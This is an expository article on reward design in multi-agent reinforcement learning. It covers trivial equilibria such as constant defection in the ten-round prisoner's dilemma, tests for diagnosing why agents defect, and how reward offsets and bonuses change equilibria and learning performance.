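# Reward design in multi-agent reinforcement learning: avoiding trivial equilibria and the distortions this causes

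## Trivial equilibria and the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Reward design is the choice of those numbers. When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The group can then settle into behaviour that no agent has a reason to abandon and from which the designer learns very little. The standard example is two agents that betray each other in every round of a repeated game. Designers often respond by changing the rewards, but this can itself distort what the agents learn.

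The original game is the one the designer wants to draw conclusions about, with its rewards unaltered. The training game is the one the agents learn in, after any changes to rewards, length or information.

### Learning among other learners

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into a choice of action, usually as a probability for each action. Training changes the policy to maximise the agent's expected return, which is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches these terms to those of game theory, where a policy is called a strategy and the discount factor is the player's patience.

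The easiest way to train several agents is to give each one a single-agent algorithm and let it treat the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is valid only while the other agents' policies stay fixed, because when all the agents learn at once, each agent's environment changes while it is learning.

In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. This is attractive because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) called this a natural curriculum in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, and used it to teach simulated bodies to wrestle, block and take penalty kicks. When they always used the newest opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training was steadier when they chose older versions at random.

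### The running game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S. The running example uses T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = -2 and lasts ten rounds. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

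| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | -2, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, -2 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs come from *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), which evaluated trained agents over exactly ten rounds. Baker separates two motives for defecting, greed (T is larger than R) and fear (P is larger than S). A prisoner's dilemma contains both, and here they are equally strong, because defecting earns 2 more than cooperating whether the other player cooperates or defects. Over ten rounds, two steady cooperators earn 20 each and two steady defectors earn 0. Players who take turns exploiting each other average 1 a round, less than the 2 they would earn by cooperating.

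One round of the game is called the stage game. A strategy for all ten rounds specifies a move for every history the player might face. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, put the number of strategies for ten rounds at around 10^308. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s, and it is the simplest form of reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and defecting against those who defect. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each in the running game. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses only the first round and finishes with -2, while the defector finishes with 4.

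### Backward induction through ten rounds

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The stage game has exactly one, mutual defection. The Nash condition is a little too weak for repeated games, because it does not check what a strategy plans for situations that never come up. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point of the game onward, including points reached only after a player deviates. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (Yang and Rinard, 2023) uses a formal version in which the strategies that remain after any k rounds of a T-round game must be a Nash equilibrium of the game of T - k rounds. The stricter condition rules out empty threats, which are punishments that the punisher would rather not carry out when the time came.

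Backward induction finds such equilibria by starting from the last round. After round ten, there is no later round in which a player could punish or reward the other, so each player gains 2 by defecting whatever the other does, and both defect. Since they will do this whatever happens in round nine, round ten adds 0 to all four cells of round nine's payoff table. Round nine therefore has the same payoffs as the stage game, and both players defect there too. (If mutual defection gave each player 1 instead of 0, round ten would add 1 to every cell, which changes no comparison.) In round eight, the outcomes of the two later rounds are already settled and again add the same amount to every cell, so the same argument applies, and it repeats back to round one.

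In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect after every possible history. In every Nash equilibrium, subgame-perfect or not, both players defect in every round actually played.

The second part needs a separate proof. Suppose a Nash equilibrium includes cooperation, and consider the last round in which a player cooperates with positive probability. In every later round, both players defect and earn 0. The cooperating player could instead defect from that round onward. It would gain 2 immediately and still earn at least 0 in each later round, because a defector never earns less than 0. The player therefore gains by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

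Baker writes that the only Nash equilibrium is all-defect, a common shorthand that is true of the moves but not quite of the strategies. Suppose one player always defects, and the other defects throughout but would keep cooperating to the end if it had ever cooperated itself. This is a Nash equilibrium because that condition is never met. It is not subgame-perfect, since having cooperated earlier is no reason to cooperate now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example of this kind, and another in which a defector changes course after the other player cooperates. The second kind needs more care with the running game's payoffs. If a defector would respond to one cooperative move by cooperating once, its opponent could lose 2 by prompting that response and gain 4 by exploiting it, so the pair would not be in equilibrium.

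Starting from full cooperation leads to the same conclusion, and this route is perhaps closer to what a pair of learners would go through. Suppose both players cooperate for k rounds and then defect, switching early to permanent defection if the other defects first. Each earns 2k. A player who defects one round sooner earns 2k + 2 and leaves the other with 2k - 4. From full cooperation, the first step is therefore to defect in round ten, which earns 22 and leaves the other player with 16. Once both do that, they earn 18 each, and a player who defects from round nine earns 20. Each step gains 2 for the player who takes it first but lowers each player's payoff by 2 once both have taken it, so after ten steps each player's payoff has fallen from 20 to 0.

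None of this is specific to the prisoner's dilemma. Yang and Rinard state the textbook theorem that if every Nash equilibrium of the stage game gives each player the same payoff, then players play a stage-game Nash equilibrium in every round of any subgame-perfect equilibrium of the finitely repeated game. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove the corresponding result for a game in which agents with changing partners decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help one another. When the last round is known, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for everyone to defect, even if they can all see the full record of who helped whom.

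The condition on the stage game matters because, when the game has several equilibria with different payoffs, players can use the last round to reward or punish earlier play. Yang and Rinard give a two-round example in which the row player could gain an extra 1 in the first round, but the column player would respond by moving to a second-round equilibrium that is worse for the row player by 2. This threat deters the row player, and it is credible because both second-round outcomes are equilibria.

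The standing objection to backward induction is that it requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on, and to stay sure even after watching the other do something the theory rules out. A player whose opponent cooperates in round one has learned that the opponent is not following the argument. Lindgren and Verendel raise this objection and note that people cooperate through most of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Zhu and colleagues find that chat-style language models often cooperate when doing so does not benefit them.

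Reinforcement learners adapt without reasoning about each other's rationality, so the question is whether adaptation leads them to the same outcome as that reasoning would. Lindgren and Verendel simulated a large population in which better-scoring strategies spread and a small share mutate. When the population contained only conditional cooperators with different stopping rounds, constant defection was stable for small enough mutation rates. They then added strategies that cooperate in the first two rounds to invite cooperation, and defectors that respond to this invitation. For a large part of the payoff range, the population then cycled among strategies without settling, although every Nash equilibrium among those strategies still had defection from the first round. Their model is not a pair of neural networks, but it gives some reason to doubt that the equilibrium predicts what learners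 will do.

### A game without a known last round

Suppose instead that after each round the game continues with probability d. No round is known to be the last, so backward induction has no final round to start from. Mathematically, d is equivalent to a discount factor, because the expected total payoff weights a payoff t rounds ahead by d^t, the probability that the game lasts that long.

Consider permanent retaliation, often called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. If both players use it, each expects

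2 + 2d + 2d² + ... = 2/(1 - d).

A player who defects now gets 4 in this round and 0 in every later one. Cooperation therefore holds when 2/(1 - d) is at least 4, which requires d to be at least 0.5. Garrido-Merchán derives the threshold for any prisoner's dilemma as (T - R)/(T - P). Cooperating is worth 3.33 at d = 0.4 and 20 at d = 0.9, while defecting is worth 4 in both cases. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting neither gains by switching to cooperation, and the pair of strategies is subgame-perfect.

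With d = 0.5 the game lasts two rounds on average. Cooperation can be an equilibrium of that game, but not of one that lasts exactly ten rounds, or exactly a thousand. Cooperation fails in the fixed-length games because the players know which round is last, and the number of rounds has little to do with it.

Tit-for-tat punishes defection more mildly than permanent retaliation does, so sustaining cooperation generally requires more patient players. To deter a player from alternating between defection and cooperation, d must be at least (T - R)/(R - S). In Garrido-Merchán's example, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is two thirds, compared with one half for permanent retaliation. In the running game both thresholds are 0.5. Under tit-for-tat, a single defection also leads the injured player to retaliate, and the two players then take turns defecting forever. Whenever d is above 0.5,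 the injured player would earn more by not retaliating. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, but the threat that sustains it is not credible.

A hard cap on the number of rounds restores the backward induction argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gregory Kavka with the observation that the players need only share knowledge of some upper bound. A simulator that ends an episode with probability 0.1 after each round but never runs past round 50 has such a bound, so in theory cooperation unravels, even though only about one episode in 175 would reach round 50. A learning algorithm is very unlikely to pick up such a faint signal.

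An open-ended game permits cooperation but doesn't require it, since always defecting remains an equilibrium at every value of d. Many other arrangements are also equilibria if the players are patient enough. For instance, one player can defect every fourth round and average 2.5 while the other keeps cooperating and averages 1. More generally, by the folk theorem, nearly any average payoffs that leave both players better off than their guaranteed minimum (0 in the running game) can come from some equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a report of agents reaching an equilibrium in such a game carries almost no information. It is more informative to report which equilibrium the learning process ends in, known as equilibrium selection.

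Agents may not learn to cooperate even when cooperation can be an equilibrium. For his baseline, Baker trained selfish agents by self-play with a stopping probability of 0.1, so d was 0.9, well above the threshold. The agents learned to defect in every round.

### What makes an equilibrium trivial

A trivial equilibrium is a stable outcome in which agents play a simple fixed strategy that ignores what others do, and from which the designer learns little. How much the designer learns depends on their purpose, so calling an equilibrium trivial is a judgement rather than a mathematical classification. Constant defection fits the definition well, because an observer who watches two agents defect for ten rounds cannot tell whether either would have reciprocated cooperation.

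The stag hunt is a second example. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag alone brings 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Greed is no longer a motive for choosing hare, since nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting stag. Fear is still a motive, because stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks the other is more than 75% likely to join in. When agents begin by acting at random, each joins in only half the time, so hare looks better from the start, and an agent that always hunts hare never finds out what its partner would have done.

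Contests can have a trivial equilibrium in which both sides stall. If a draw earns a reward of 0 and attacking a prepared defender loses more often than it wins, holding back is the best reply to an opponent who holds back. Wang and Soatto, in *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford course report, describe agents in a 20-turn wargame that drifted into passive play, ran out the clock and jointly preserved their scores. This happened after the designers added penalties for losses and for costly actions; under the game's own scoring, later agents kept beating earlier ones. Bansal and colleagues prevented stalling in their wrestling contest by penalizing both sides 1000 for a draw, the same as for a loss.

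One reason to avoid such outcomes is that they stop learning. *GameSmith* (2026) trains language models by self-play on contests where a draw returns 0 to both sides, so a drawn game gives neither side a reason to prefer one way of playing over another. The share of draws on three hand-written games rose from about 10 percent to between 25 and 31 percent by the end of training, but stayed between 3 and 15 percent on a large generated collection of games. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) raises a related worry that, when one model sets problems for another to solve during training, a clever enough problem-setter has winning strategies that leave the solver with nothing useful to learn.

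Another reason is the range of opponents the agents have met. Baker observes that an agent trained against a mixture of constant defectors and tit-for-tat players would learn to follow its opponent's lead. Two learners that have both collapsed into defection never encounter that mixture, so they don't learn to reciprocate. A designer who hoped to study reciprocity, or to compare two algorithms by how much of it they produce, finds none either way.

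### When the trivial outcome is the correct answer

Those zeros may still be right if the question was what self-interested agents do in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma when they know which round is the last. In theory they defect in every round, so agents that learn to do so have learned the game properly. Altering the game to make them cooperate gives them a different problem to solve. Much the same holds in open-ended games with agents that heavily discount future rewards. Garrido-Merchán remarks that an experiment reporting defection at a discount factor of 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 measures the threshold of one half and reveals nothing about the learning algorithm.

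Economists have faced this difficulty for decades. In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) list how others have restored cooperation in games of known length: hiding information from the players, making the horizon uncertain, limiting the players' rationality, bringing in outside enforcement, or accepting as stable any outcome from which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. In the running example, that amount would have to be 2, the gain from defecting only in round ten. They object that these changes leave it unclear whether the poor outcome is a fundamental limit of finite games. They instead let players deposit money with a neutral intermediary, who returns it at the end unless they have defected. The stage payoffs stay the same, and a deposit of more than 2 would outweigh the gain from defecting in the last round. But the intermediary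 changes the game, so agents trained this way would provide evidence about games with deposits rather than the original game.

The defection of Baker's selfish agents is harder to explain. Nothing in their training game forced them to defect, so a known last round cannot be the cause, and finding the cause requires further tests.

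## Finding out why the agents settle on defection

Two agents that defect in every round behave the same way whether the game leaves them no alternative or the training code has a bug. A large enough bonus for cooperation will probably produce cooperation in both cases and hide the bug, so it is better to find the cause first. There are three possible causes. Defection may be the only equilibrium outcome of the training game. Cooperation may also be an equilibrium, but learning still ends in defection, which is an equilibrium selection problem. Or the learner may be unable to find a good response even to a partner whose policy is fixed.

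### Solving a small version exactly

We can calculate whether the training game has a cooperative equilibrium. In a two-round version of the running example, a player's plan consists of a first move and a second move for each first move the other player might make. That gives eight plans and 64 pairs of plans, and a short program can check every pair to see whether either player would gain by switching plans. Neither player would gain in only one pair, where both defect first and then defect whatever the other did. Ten rounds allow too many plans to list, but backward induction gives the same answer.

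The program has to solve the game as the agents see it. Suppose they play ten rounds but observe only the moves of the previous round, so that round ten looks like round five. A deterministic strategy is now an opening move plus a reply to each of four possible previous rounds, which makes 32 strategies. Mutual tit-for-tat becomes an equilibrium, and the running game's payoffs make this easy to check. Cooperating always costs a player 2 and always gives the other player 4. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates in round one, and then once for every time the agent cooperated in rounds one to nine. The agent's total is therefore

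4 + 2 × (cooperative moves in rounds 1 to 9) - 2 × (cooperative moves in round 10).

Against tit-for-tat, the most an agent can earn over ten rounds is 22, by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round. An agent that cannot recognise round ten can earn at most 20, by always cooperating. Tit-for-tat earns the same 20 against itself, so if two such agents both play it, neither gains by switching to another strategy.

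For the endless game with discounting, Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, worked through all sixteen deterministic strategies that depend only on the previous round. They asked which of them are best responses to themselves after every possible previous round. Constant defection always qualifies. Permanent retaliation qualifies above its usual threshold, 0.5 in the running game. The only other one is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. It needs a discount factor above (T - R)/(R - P). In the running game that ratio is 1, so no discount factor is high enough. (A constant defector facing win-stay, lose-shift collects 4 and 0 in turn. That averages 2, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 4 comes first.)

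Baker's selfish agents played an open-ended game in which permanent retaliation was an equilibrium, so they defected either because of equilibrium selection or because the learner could not find good responses.

### Training one agent against a fixed partner

Freezing one agent on tit-for-tat and training only the other tests the learner by itself. Because the partner no longer changes, this is an ordinary single-agent problem with a definite answer. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, compute such answers for infinitely repeated games scored by average payoff. They prove that there is always a deterministic best response to a partner who remembers one round and plays each move with some positive probability in every situation.

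In the running game, the target is 22 for an agent that can tell which round it is and 20 for one that cannot. Always defecting earns 4, while choosing at random earns 12 on average. An agent that finishes near 4 has therefore learned to do worse than chance, and equilibrium theory does not justify that result.

The one exception is an agent that discounts future rewards too heavily. Each cooperative move lowers its reward by 2 now and raises it by 4 in the next round, so cooperation is worthwhile only if 4γ is greater than 2, which means a discount factor γ above 0.5. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 is right to defect against tit-for-tat, so the designer should check the discount factor before looking for bugs.

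The choice of fixed partner also matters. Usui and Ueda trained a learner against a partner that defected permanently after the learner's first defection. The payoffs were 6, 4, 1 and 0, and the discount factor was 0.2, low enough that always defecting was the best response. The learner still came to cooperate after mutual cooperation. It could defect against a cooperating partner only once per run, so it never got enough data to value that move correctly. When they made the partner choose the wrong move 1% of the time, the learner found the best response. Here the shortage of data led to mistaken cooperation, but it could equally hide the benefits of cooperating. Tit-for-tat is a better test partner because a single cooperative move restores its cooperation.

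### Starting both agents on tit-for-tat

If the learner passes, the problem arises when two of them learn together. The designer can start both agents with tit-for-tat, either by writing the policy in directly or by training a network to imitate it, and then continue normal training. If the agents stay cooperative from this start but defect from a random one, they have a selection problem, meaning that cooperation is stable but training from the random start doesn't reach it.

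If cooperation collapses, it helps to plot the cooperation rate separately for each round. When the last round is the cause, defection should appear first in round ten and then spread to earlier rounds, as in the backward induction argument. If cooperation falls in every round at once, that suggests the agents are losing their reciprocity. Learners occasionally make random moves to explore, and when one of these is a defection between tit-for-tat players, each agent can do better by forgiving. Once both agents forgive everything, defecting earns 4 a round and goes unpunished.

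Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a decline of this kind. In their simulations, the players first become tolerant of each other's defections, then cooperation becomes unstable and constant defection takes over. They suggest treating this tolerance as an early warning.

Usui and Ueda find that tit-for-tat is not in general a resting point of mutual learning, whereas permanent retaliation is one above the threshold. A collapse from tit-for-tat therefore doesn't prove that cooperation is unstable. The test is worth repeating with agents that start from permanent retaliation and explore less. Exploration matters here because one slip ends cooperation for the rest of the episode. If each agent slips on 5% of its moves, only about 36% of ten-round episodes pass without a slip, compared with about 82%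 if each slips on 1%.

### Changing the length and hiding the round

The same tests can show whether the agents defect because they know which round is last. The agents start on tit-for-tat in two versions of the ten-round game, one where they see the round number and one where they don't. If cooperation survives only in the version without the number, the known ending caused the collapse. Hiding the round number may not be enough, since an agent with a long memory can count the rounds. For such agents, the length of the game has to vary.

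A one-round game is a useful control, because any working learner should defect in it. Longer games with a visible round number need more care, because defection starts in the last round and has to spread back through more rounds. A designer who stops training early may mistake cooperation that is slowly unravelling for stable cooperation.

### Why learners miss a cooperative equilibrium

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) uses a six-round prisoner's dilemma with the running game's payoffs halved and then lowered by 2. Two naive learners, which follow their own reward and ignore the fact that the other is learning, always defect in this game, a result the paper credits to earlier work. The short, fixed length does not seem to be the cause, because the agents see only the last pair of moves and so cannot single out round six. By the argument above, mutual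 tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium among the policies available to them. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns -6 and always defecting earns -10. Another training method, described below, does teach a small neural network tit-for-tat in this game. The naive learners' defection therefore looks like a failure of selection, in which a cooperative equilibrium exists but their training does not reach it.

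The agents probably settle on defection because they learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate. Wang and Lin show that always defecting is the best response to a partner whose chance of cooperating does not depend on the previous round. Untrained agents are roughly that kind of partner because they move more or less at random, so each is correct to start defecting against the other.

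The running game's payoffs show roughly how responsive a partner must be for cooperation to benefit the agent. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability y after the agent cooperates and with probability z after the agent defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 2 now and adds 4γ(y - z) in the next round. At γ = 0.9, the agent gains from cooperating only if y exceeds z by more than 0.56. Untrained agents start with a difference near zero, and nothing in their early experience increases it.

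### How much depends on the algorithm

Some simple learners do escape from defection. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves this for Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the estimated future reward of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Two copies of the agent share one table and see only the previous round. The paper is motivated by pricing software, where cooperation between sellers raises prices for customers.

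The proof starts from constant defection and requires "optimistic" initial estimates, which are higher than experience will justify. In the version without exploration it has three stages:

1. Both copies defect, and each round brings the estimate for defecting after mutual defection closer to its true, low value. The estimate for cooperating there stays where it was, because nobody tries it. Eventually it is the higher of the two, and both copies cooperate.
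2. The copies now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls until it drops below the untested estimate for cooperating.
3. Both copies go on cooperating, and what they earn confirms the estimate. They have arrived at win-stay, lose-shift.

The initial estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must exceed the value of defecting forever, and the one for cooperating after mutual cooperation must lie between the value of alternating and the value of cooperating forever. In the simulations, breaking any one of the conditions prevented the result. When the agents explore, they come to cooperate with high probability if the exploration rate and the learning rate (how far each new experience moves an estimate) are small enough. Bertrand and colleagues saw no cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2. They also trained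 a small neural network, first against a random partner and then against itself, and it reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

There are two reasons not to expect this in the running game. First, the threshold for the discount factor, (T - R)/(R - P), was 0.125 in their experiments, well below the 0.6 they used, but in the running game no discount factor is high enough. Second, the shared table makes both copies switch to cooperation in the same round, so the first attempt earns R. Separate learners would often switch at different times, and a lone cooperator gets S. Bertrand and colleagues say that their proof depends on self-play, though they cite simulations in which separate learners still cooperate most of the time.

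Earlier results show that no fully cooperative equilibrium exists for Q-learners with no memory of the previous round. Such an agent expects the same future reward whichever move it makes, so it picks the move with the higher immediate reward. If the agents defect, it is worth checking that their input includes the previous round's moves.

Similarly, Ding and colleagues find that their agents settle on something like win-stay, lose-shift when the learning rate is low and the discount factor is high, and on constant defection otherwise. So results from one algorithm with one set of parameters are seldom enough to conclude that reinforcement learners defect in this game.

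### Remedies that leave the rewards alone

**Random stopping.** Ending the game with a fixed probability after each round removes the known last round. To keep an average of ten rounds, the game should continue with probability 0.9. If the agents also discount future rewards, the continuation probability is multiplied by the discount factor. For example, 0.6 and 0.8 are each above the running game's threshold of 0.5, but their product, 0.48, is just below it. Random stopping changes the length of the game and what the players know about it. It adds cooperative equilibria without removing defection, and it can fail when used alone, as it did with Baker's selfish agents.

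**Uncertainty about the partner's type.** In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) kept the known last round but let each player be unsure of the other's motives. If there is a small chance that a player is committed to tit-for-tat, a self-interested player has a reason to imitate that type, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal its motives and end cooperation. When the other player is about to cooperate, defecting now earns 4 and nothing afterwards. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round earns 2 + 4p, where p is the chance that the other player will still be cooperating. Waiting to defect is better when p is above one half.

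Kreps and his co-authors showed that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the initial doubt, not on the length of the game. A long game is therefore mostly cooperative, with defection near the end. Ten rounds may be too few to sustain cooperation if the doubt is very small. In training, a designer can create the doubt by substituting a scripted tit-for-tat player in some episodes without telling the learner. This changes the players' information, and any cooperation that follows is evidence about a population in which some players are committed to reciprocity.

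**Varied partners.** A fixed mixture of partners can make reciprocity the best response from the start. Suppose half of an agent's partners in the running game play tit-for-tat and half always defect. An agent then averages 0 if it always cooperates, 2 if it always defects, and 10 if it opens with cooperation, copies its partner and defects in round ten. The stage payoffs and the length stay the same, but the designer has chosen the population the agent adapts to. The partners have to behave differently from one another, so sampling older copies of an agent doesn't help if they all defected. Baker instead varied his agents' social preferences, which does alter their rewards.

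**Learners that model other learners.** A naive learner treats its partner's policy as fixed and adjusts θ₁ to increase its expected return V(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are its own and its partner's policy parameters. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead increases V(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's predicted next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, so LOLA's updates can favor reciprocating because it teaches the partner to cooperate.

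Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation of why this works, using the running game with its payoffs halved. A learning-aware agent paired with a naive one learns extortion, a policy that makes cooperation the partner's best response but gives the extorter the larger share. When two extorters then train against each other, both learn to cooperate. In a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents, mutual constant defection is no longer an equilibrium, and agents that start there learn to cooperate. A group of only learning-aware agents stays stuck in defection, because none of them can watch another learn. Two LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few learning steps ahead, but when they look many steps ahead, they try to extort each other and both do badly.

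Meulemans and colleagues leave the payoffs unchanged but extend the episode, so that the agent maximises its reward over a long stretch of its partner's training. Cooperation therefore depends on partners that are still learning, and the naive ones get the smaller share of the reward.

Aghajohari and colleagues instead train the agent against a "detective" that approximates the best response to it. In the six-round game, the detective searches all its possible move sequences for the most profitable one, and the agent adjusts its policy to do well against that choice. The agent learns tit-for-tat, but only with an added term that rewards it for doing well against itself. Without that term, it opens with defection and then copies its partner, so two such agents would defect throughout. They prove that in symmetric games the added term is equivalent to making the two agents share their rewards,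 so this method belongs partly with the remedies that alter rewards.

### From test result to remedy

More than one row can apply, because a game with a known last round may also have a faulty learner. The scores refer to the running game.

| Test result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The trained agent scores near 4 against fixed tit-for-tat, with a discount factor above 0.5 | The learner cannot find a good response | Check the code, inputs, exploration and learning rate |
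| The same score, with a discount factor below 0.5 | Defection is the best response for so impatient an agent | Raise the discount factor, or accept the result |
| The exact solution contains only defection, and cooperation unravels from the last round | The agents know when the game ends | Accept the result, or use random stopping or uncertainty about types |
| Cooperation survives from a tit-for-tat start but never appears from a random one | Equilibrium selection | Varied partners, optimistic initial estimates or learning-aware agents |
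| Cooperation is an equilibrium but falls in all rounds at once from a tit-for-tat start | The agents are losing their reciprocity | Less exploration, a lower learning rate, or some constant defectors among the partners |

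## Adding constants and bonuses to the payoffs

If remedies that leave the rewards unchanged do not work, the designer can change the payoffs. The simplest change is a reward offset, a constant added to an agent's reward in every round, whatever the agent does. The agent receives a bonus only when a given action or joint outcome occurs. Offsets have more side effects than one might expect, and the effect of a bonus depends heavily on what triggers it.

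### Offsets when the length is fixed

Suppose the designer adds c to every payoff in the running game. Each player's ten-round total then rises by 10c, whatever strategies the players use. The difference between any two totals stays the same, so the change doesn't affect whether a player benefits from switching strategies. The same holds partway through the game, where every possible remaining total rises by c times the number of rounds left. The Nash equilibria and the subgame-perfect equilibria are therefore exactly those of the original game. This is also true with discounting, where every ten-round total rises by c(1 + γ + ... + γ^9).

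With c = 3, each agent receives 5 under mutual cooperation and 3 under mutual defection. No payoff is negative any more, but an agent still receives 2 more by defecting than by cooperating, whether the other agent cooperates (7 instead of 5) or defects (3 instead of 1).

This result still holds if the game stops at random, as long as the agents cannot influence when it stops. If the game continues with probability 0.9 after each round, it lasts 10 rounds on average, so the offset adds 10c to every expected total. The two agents can have different offsets, since each compares only its own totals. A later section covers other questions that one-sided changes raise.

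*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which twelve agents gather apples and each loses 0.01 reward at every step. Since every episode lasts 250 steps, the penalty lowers each agent's total reward by 2.5 before discounting and doesn't change any agent's incentives.

### When agents can end the episode

Now suppose an agent may leave before any round, which ends the episode with no reward for the remaining rounds. If its partner always defects and never leaves, the agent earns 0 under the original payoffs whether it leaves or stays and defects. With c = -1, staying and defecting for all ten rounds earns it -10, so it should leave at once. With c = +1, staying earns it 10. Ten rounds of mutual defection are therefore an equilibrium outcome at c = +1 but not at c = -1.

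Two agents that always cooperate each earn 2 + c per round, so neither gains by leaving unless c is below -2. An offset of -1 would therefore break up pairs of defectors but leave pairs of cooperators together. A designer could easily mistake this for evidence that the agents had learned from the original game to avoid defectors.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of test tasks built on this principle. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early. In one task every reward is +1, so the agent should stay, and in the other every reward is -1, so it should leave. The tasks test algorithms that imitate an expert by first inferring a reward from its behaviour. Two implementations of one such algorithm matched the expert when the agent should stay and did worse than random when it should leave. A third implementation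 succeeded at leaving and failed at staying. Such a bias is easy to miss, because an algorithm that always prolongs the episode looks skilled in any task where the goal is to stay alive.

The effect can be very large. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum, adding an offset that made the rewards either all positive or all negative. With one standard type of algorithm, the average score was about 8,660 with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones. Like most software, the algorithm counted everything after the end of an episode as worth 0, so when every reward was negative, agents did best by failing early. Kobayashi fixed this by assigning a deliberately low value to whatever follows the end, which raised the average score with negative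 rewards to about 8,130.

If the game's maximum length is known, a more direct correction is to keep adding the offset for the rounds that agents skip. With c = -1, an agent that leaves before round four would receive -7 when it leaves, or -1 for each of the seven missed rounds. Every total then changes by 10c again, and leaving is exactly as attractive as in the original game.

### Offsets that disrupt learning

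An offset that does not change the equilibria can still stop an agent from learning well. Many algorithms estimate the value of each state, which is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent can expect from there on. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reward Centering* that adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends raises all these values by c/(1 - γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, an offset of 100 raises them by 10,000. This shared increase does not affect which action is best, but the learner has to estimate it separately for every state, and small percentage errors in such a large number can hide the differences between actions.

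The problem exists to some degree whenever the average reward is far from 0. In one published example, an agent cycles through three states and receives a reward of 3 on one of the three steps. At γ = 0.8, the values of the states are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gap between the best and worst states is about 2 in both cases, but the constant included in all three values grows from 5 to 100.

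In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) measured how much adding a constant to every reward harms performance. They trained four widely used algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on 15 tasks in which simulated robots walk, swim, reach or push without a time limit. The robot was never reset to its starting position in five tasks, was reset after a fall in another five, and could choose when to reset in the remaining five. They ran each algorithm ten times on each task, for 3 million steps per run, with the normal rewards and again with 100 added to every reward. They then subtracted the 100 and calculated how much of its advantage over random action each algorithm had lost.

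On a running task with resets after falls, DDPG lost 93% of its advantage, TD3 96%, SAC 55% and PPO 70%. On the corresponding task with a humanoid robot, three of the four algorithms performed worse than random action. Wan and colleagues report a negative change in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, and say that subtracting 100 from every reward had similar effects.

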